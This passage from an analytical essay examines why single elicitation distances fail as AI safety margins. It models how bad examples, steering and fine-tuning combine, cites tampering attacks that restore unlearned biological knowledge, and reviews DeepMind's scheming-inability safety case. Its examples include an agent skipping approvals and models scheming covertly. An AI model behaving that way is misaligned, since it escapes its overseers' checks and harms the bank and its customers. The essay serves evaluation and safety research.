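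A search for failures that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a grid of runs without failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of completing 299 independent runs without a failure. The evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on how often the search would succeed against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one search that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts without a failure in a test for a failure rate of 0.1% against 0.05%. If they are 90% and 85%, five such searches together provide less evidence than that one.

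The developer can estimate both chances before relying on a search. It could train one version of the agent to skip approvals only under a particular combination of pressures, then see how often the search finds that combination. It could also run the search on a version that has already done well on the full grid and see how often the search reports a failure.

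## Can a single elicitation distance serve as a safety margin?

Testing every combination of pressures takes a lot of work, so a developer may be tempted to rely on one number. The developer of the bank's agent could argue that it is safe by a wide margin because it starts skipping approvals only when its context holds 200 bad examples, while ordinary work supplies about three, less than a sixtieth of that number.

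Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, tests that failed to draw out what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards. The code's definition doesn't include a unit or formula, so a developer could offer an elicitation distance as the margin.

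The argument's most important unstated premise is that the other pressures are either absent in use or already present in the test. The developer found the figure of 200 in a test without fine-tuning, a six-hour log or an insistent employee, but the bank's agent has all three.

Using a single elicitation distance as a safety margin also assumes that an example in the test is the same unit as an example in use. An example in a test may be a complete exchange in which the assistant skips an approval, while an example in a real log may be one line of tool output. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call a broader version of this assumption "scaffold-generalization", the assumption that a model's answers to a described situation carry over to its behaviour once software gives it tools and a stream of real inputs. They doubt it, partly because an agent may act on facts that nobody has stated and can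 take many more actions than the few a test question offers.

Finally, the argument assumes that little happens before the failure point. A distance of 200 examples means only that the rate reaches the developer's chosen threshold at 200 examples. At three examples, the rate could be negligible or just under that threshold.

### Half of one pressure and half of another

Take again the invented model that follows the additive equation of Bigelow and colleagues:

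log o = m − 6 + √N.

If we define failure as a 50% chance of bad behaviour, the elicitation distances are N = 36 examples and m = 6 units of steering. The table shows what happens at half of each distance.

| Load | Log-odds | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 18 examples | −1.8 | 14.7% |
| 3 units of steering | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Both | +1.2 | 78% |

A developer who tested each pressure alone would report a safety factor of two for both, yet together, each at half the level that would cause failure alone, they take the model well past its failure point. The two effects don't need to interact in log-odds for this to happen. The model starts 6 below an even chance. The examples add 4.2 and the steering adds 3, whether or not the other is present, for a total of 7.2.

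Additivity would make the margin unreliable even if examples had no diminishing returns. If N/6 replaces √N, both distances stay the same. Each pressure at half its distance then adds 3 to the log-odds, and the two together bring the model exactly to an even chance. More generally, if k pressures add and each has constant returns, they can cause a failure when each is at 1/k of its distance. A safety factor of four for each pressure therefore leaves no margin when four of them act together.

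Diminishing returns make the problem worse because the first half of a distance supplies more than half of the log-odds needed for failure. In the original equation, 18 examples, half the distance, supply 71%. The model reaches an even chance of failure at only 38% of both distances, or about 14 examples and 2.3 units of steering. If four pressures all followed a square-root law, a fraction f of each distance would supply √f of the log-odds needed. Together they would supply all of it when 4√f = 1, which is a sixteenth of each distance. Pressures that have little effect at first and much more later would do the opposite, and the single distances would make the combination look more dangerous than it is.

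The size of the margin also depends on the threshold. If normal use supplied four examples, the model would misbehave in 1.8% of runs. With a 50% threshold for failure, the safety factor would be nine. With a 1% threshold, the model would already have failed at two examples.

If the effects add in log-odds, a developer that has measured the full curve for each pressure can calculate the joint rate. A single elicitation distance fails as a safety margin because it is only one point on one of those curves.

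### When context controls the effect

Even the full curves are not enough if one pressure controls the effect of another. Consider again the invented weight update that acted strongly on code-like prompts and weakly on ordinary questions. If s multiplies the size of the update, the log-odds of a misaligned answer are

log o = −7 + 2.5·s·(a·h),

where a·h measures how closely the prompt's activations match the pattern in the update. For an ordinary question, a·h is 0.1, and an even chance requires s = 28. For a code-like prompt, a·h is 2, and s = 1.4 is enough. A developer who used only ordinary questions would report a distance twenty times too long.

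The long distance doesn't even roughly predict the short one. If a·h for ordinary questions were 0.01, the reported distance would rise to 280, but the distance for code-like prompts would stay at 1.4. Testing the prompt alone would not help, because without the update (s = 0) the prompt has no effect and no finite distance. The GPT-4o models trained on diluted insecure code behaved much like this. They looked safe on ordinary questions but not on code-like ones.

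Dependence between conditions can also help a safety case, because if a failure requires two conditions, ruling out either one is enough. Google DeepMind used this reasoning to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the company's argument that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation, and that the model lacked one or the other.

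Google DeepMind had reasoned that a model under ordinary oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because people under similar oversight can't cause it. The reviewers questioned this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of erroneous orders that cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. They don't prove that a scheming model could cause severe harm without stealth, but they undermine the claim that ordinary oversight prevents such harm.

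If the bank tried to prevent misbehaviour by changing the format of its support tickets, it would likewise have to show that no other cue brings out the behaviour. That could be hard, since in one experiment even a prompt forbidding unexpected characters brought back the Hitler persona.

### How structural engineers combine loads

Structural engineers, who have used safety margins for much longer, don't infer a building's response to combined loads from one load alone. In Europe, the rules come from the European Union's *Eurocode* (2002), and BSI's *Eurocode* (2026) is a newer British edition. The design guide *Steel Buildings in Europe* gives two combinations for a building with permanent load G, snow load S and wind load W:

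snow leading: 1.35G + 1.5S + 0.9W

wind leading: 1.35G + 1.5W + 0.75S.

The engineer calculates the effect of each combination on a part of the building, and neither effect may exceed that part's resistance. The factors 1.35 and 1.5 allow for loads heavier than expected. The secondary load gets a smaller factor, either 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6) or 0.75 (1.5 × 0.5), because the heaviest snow and the strongest wind seldom coincide.

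Suppose the permanent load has an effect of 100 units on a beam, snow 60 and wind 40. A check of the permanent load with snow gives 225, and a check of the permanent load with wind gives 195. A check of all three, with snow as the leading variable load, gives 261. A beam with a resistance of 240 would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

Compression along a column and bending across it are different kinds of load, so engineers also need a formula for how they use up the column's strength together. The commentary to the American steel specification by AISC (2019), the American Institute of Steel Construction, traces how this formula changed. In 1923, designers added the two stresses and compared the sum with a single limit. From 1936, they divided each stress by its own limit:

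f_a/F_a + f_b/F_b ≤ 1.

Here f_a is the stress from compression, f_b is the stress from bending, and F_a and F_b are the limits when each stress acts alone. This has the same form as Loewe's equation for drug mixtures, with the two limits in place of elicitation distances.

In 1961, AISC revised its formula to include an interaction between compression and bending. When a column bends slightly, the compression acting on it bends it further. The new formula therefore divided the bending term by 1 − f_a/F′_e, where F′_e reflects the column's resistance to buckling. (It also had a factor for how bending varies along the column, taken as 1 here.) Suppose that a slender column is at 40% of its limit for compression and 40% of its limit for bending, and that f_a/F′_e is also 0.4. The 1936 formula gives a total of 0.8, which passes, but the 1961 formula gives 0.4 + 0.4/0.6 = 1.07, which fails because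 it exceeds 1.

The present formula dates from 1986. When compression P is at least 20% of the column's strength P_n, the requirement is

P/P_n + (8/9)·(M/M_n) ≤ 1,

where M is the bending load, including the extra bending from compression, and M_n is the strength in bending alone. AISC notes that the two separate strengths fix the endpoints of the curve. They leave its shape open, and the shape decides how much of one load is safe in the presence of the other.

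| Curve | First load, at half its limit | Share of the second load's limit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Steel formula of 1986 | Compression | 56% of bending |
| Straight line (1936, or Loewe) | Either | 50% of the other |
| Invented model | Steering | 25% of examples |

These formulas work because engineers know much more than the endpoints. They can compare different forces by dividing each one by the matching strength. Weather records show how large the loads become, and the Eurocode bases its snow and wind loads on values that have a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Engineers have also checked the 1986 curve, which almost coincides with the exact one for a common type of steel section bent in its strong direction and is very conservative for solid bars. Even so, an assumption in AISC's 2005 specification led to overestimates of the strength of some members, which the 2010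 edition corrected.

For language models, dividing each pressure by its elicitation distance would also give comparable fractions, but little else in the method used for wind and snow applies. Developers have no public equivalent of weather records for the bad examples, deadlines and repeated demands that agents meet. They also should not assume that the worst pressures rarely coincide. A longer task leaves more time for tools to fail, a deadline to approach and an employee to lose patience, so the pressures on the bank's agent probably rise together. Attackers also deliberately look for the worst combination of pressures.

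The curve between the endpoints is mostly unknown too. Researchers have mapped it in detail only for context and steering, mainly in small models answering yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning is a further difficulty. A customer's fine-tuning adds pressure of its own and can also change how a model responds to every other pressure the developer has measured, whereas steel keeps roughly the same strength once a building is up.

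### What one distance is still good for

A single distance can help a developer compare models. If two versions differ only in their starting log-odds, the one that needs more examples to fail is also safer at any fixed amount of steering. But the ranking can reverse if the models respond to examples at different rates. Suppose a second model follows log o = m − 2 + (2/7)√N. Without steering, it fails at 49 examples and the first model fails at 36, so the second looks safer. With one unit of steering, the second fails at about 12 examples and the first at 25.

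The developer can also measure a distance with the other pressures already applied. In the first model, 3 units of steering reduce the distance from 36 examples to 9. If normal use supplies four examples, the safety factor falls from 9 to 2.25, and the rate of bad behaviour at four examples is already 27%. For the bank, such a test would start with an agent fine-tuned on its support data and given a six-hour log and five demands, then add bad examples until the agent failed. The bank would learn far more from this than from a distance measured on the original model, though the result would apply only to the chosen levels of the other pressures.

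A single distance could also be conservative if the test applies more pressure than the model will meet in use. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, draw on the engineering principle that safety-critical systems should withstand stresses at least as extreme as those they will meet. They tested whether the results of tampering with a model's weights or activations predict how well it would resist untried prompt attacks.

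"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn dangerous biological knowledge. It tested eight copies saved during training with each method, plus one model from earlier work, for a total of 65. Each model underwent five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and a multiple-choice test measured how much knowledge returned. Guessing scores about 25% on this test. The table shows the best copy from four of the methods.

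| Unlearning method | Score without attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. Tampering results also improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would do. With four predictors, the correlation was 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 when some of the predictors were tampering attacks.

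Three underlying components explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which Che and colleagues take as a sign that different attacks work through related mechanisms. If so, a model's resistance to one attack should help predict its resistance to others.

This supports using fine-tuning as a cautious test but doesn't establish it as a bound, because the secret attack beat fine-tuning on 5 of the 65 models. All 65 came from one small model. Most were successive copies from the same few training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

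The main experiment also measured a capability, namely whether the model could still answer. In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring disposition, the researchers tried to make nine versions of the model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but with only nine models they found no clear evidence that success with one predicted success with the other. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a separate multi-turn attack developed by the company Haize Labs. These results compare one attack with another, so they don't show how well a prompt attack would work on a model that a customer had already fine-tuned, which the bank needs to know.

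A very strong test can be too strict to be useful. Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 percentage points from every unlearning method that had left the model generally useful, using at most 16 steps of fine-tuning. With Representation Rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered only 2 points, while tampering recovered 40. A developer who required models to survive fine-tuning would reject nearly all of them, including some that resist prompts well. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering best, but its models often struggled to write fluently, so damage to the models may partly explain their apparent strength.

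*TamperBench* (2026) later tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely fail. It compares forms of tampering, so support for using tampering attacks to bound unseen prompt attacks still comes mainly from Che and colleagues' results. The most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines two pressures by building a jailbreak into the harmful training data.

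### What a safety case could claim

Instead of a single distance, a developer could report a boundary: the combinations it tested, the highest failure rate consistent with the results, and the combinations it left out. For the bank's agent, the claim might read:

> This version of the agent skips fewer than 1% of approvals on the listed tasks in each of 24 tested combinations. These cover fine-tuning on up to 5,000 of the bank's support conversations, logs of up to 200,000 tokens containing up to ten skipped approvals, and up to five demands from an employee in the listed wordings. The developer has not tested deadlines, hostile text in tool outputs, changes to the model's activations or other training data. The claim no longer applies if the model, its tools or its training data change.

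The developer can calculate how many runs the statistical part of this claim requires. Kaur's figure of 299 runs without a failure covers only one combination. For 95% confidence in all 24 limits at once, each combination needs about 615 such runs, and more if any run fails or if the runs share tasks.

Testing only the combination with the most of every pressure is not enough, because more pressure does not always raise the failure rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers far more often after two examples of bad financial advice than after 64, and strong steering can hide a bad disposition by garbling the output. The developer should therefore also test some intermediate combinations, and say that its claim depends on there being no worse ones between those it tested.

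The bank also has to enforce the limits in use. Software can stop the agent when its log reaches 200,000 tokens and refer an employee's sixth demand to a supervisor. The bank would then not have to guess how long the log might get or how often an employee might insist.

Because Google DeepMind's safety case did not state the limits of its claim, its reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered human misuse combined with scheming, whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They recommended specifying what observed behaviour would invalidate the case, especially since the company was working to improve some of the capabilities that the case relied on the model lacking.

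The European code already requires something similar. Developers must report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold, and a list of untested combinations would fit naturally in that report. The code also calls for safeguards that are robust to adversarial pressure, such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", but doesn't specify whether they must withstand both at once.
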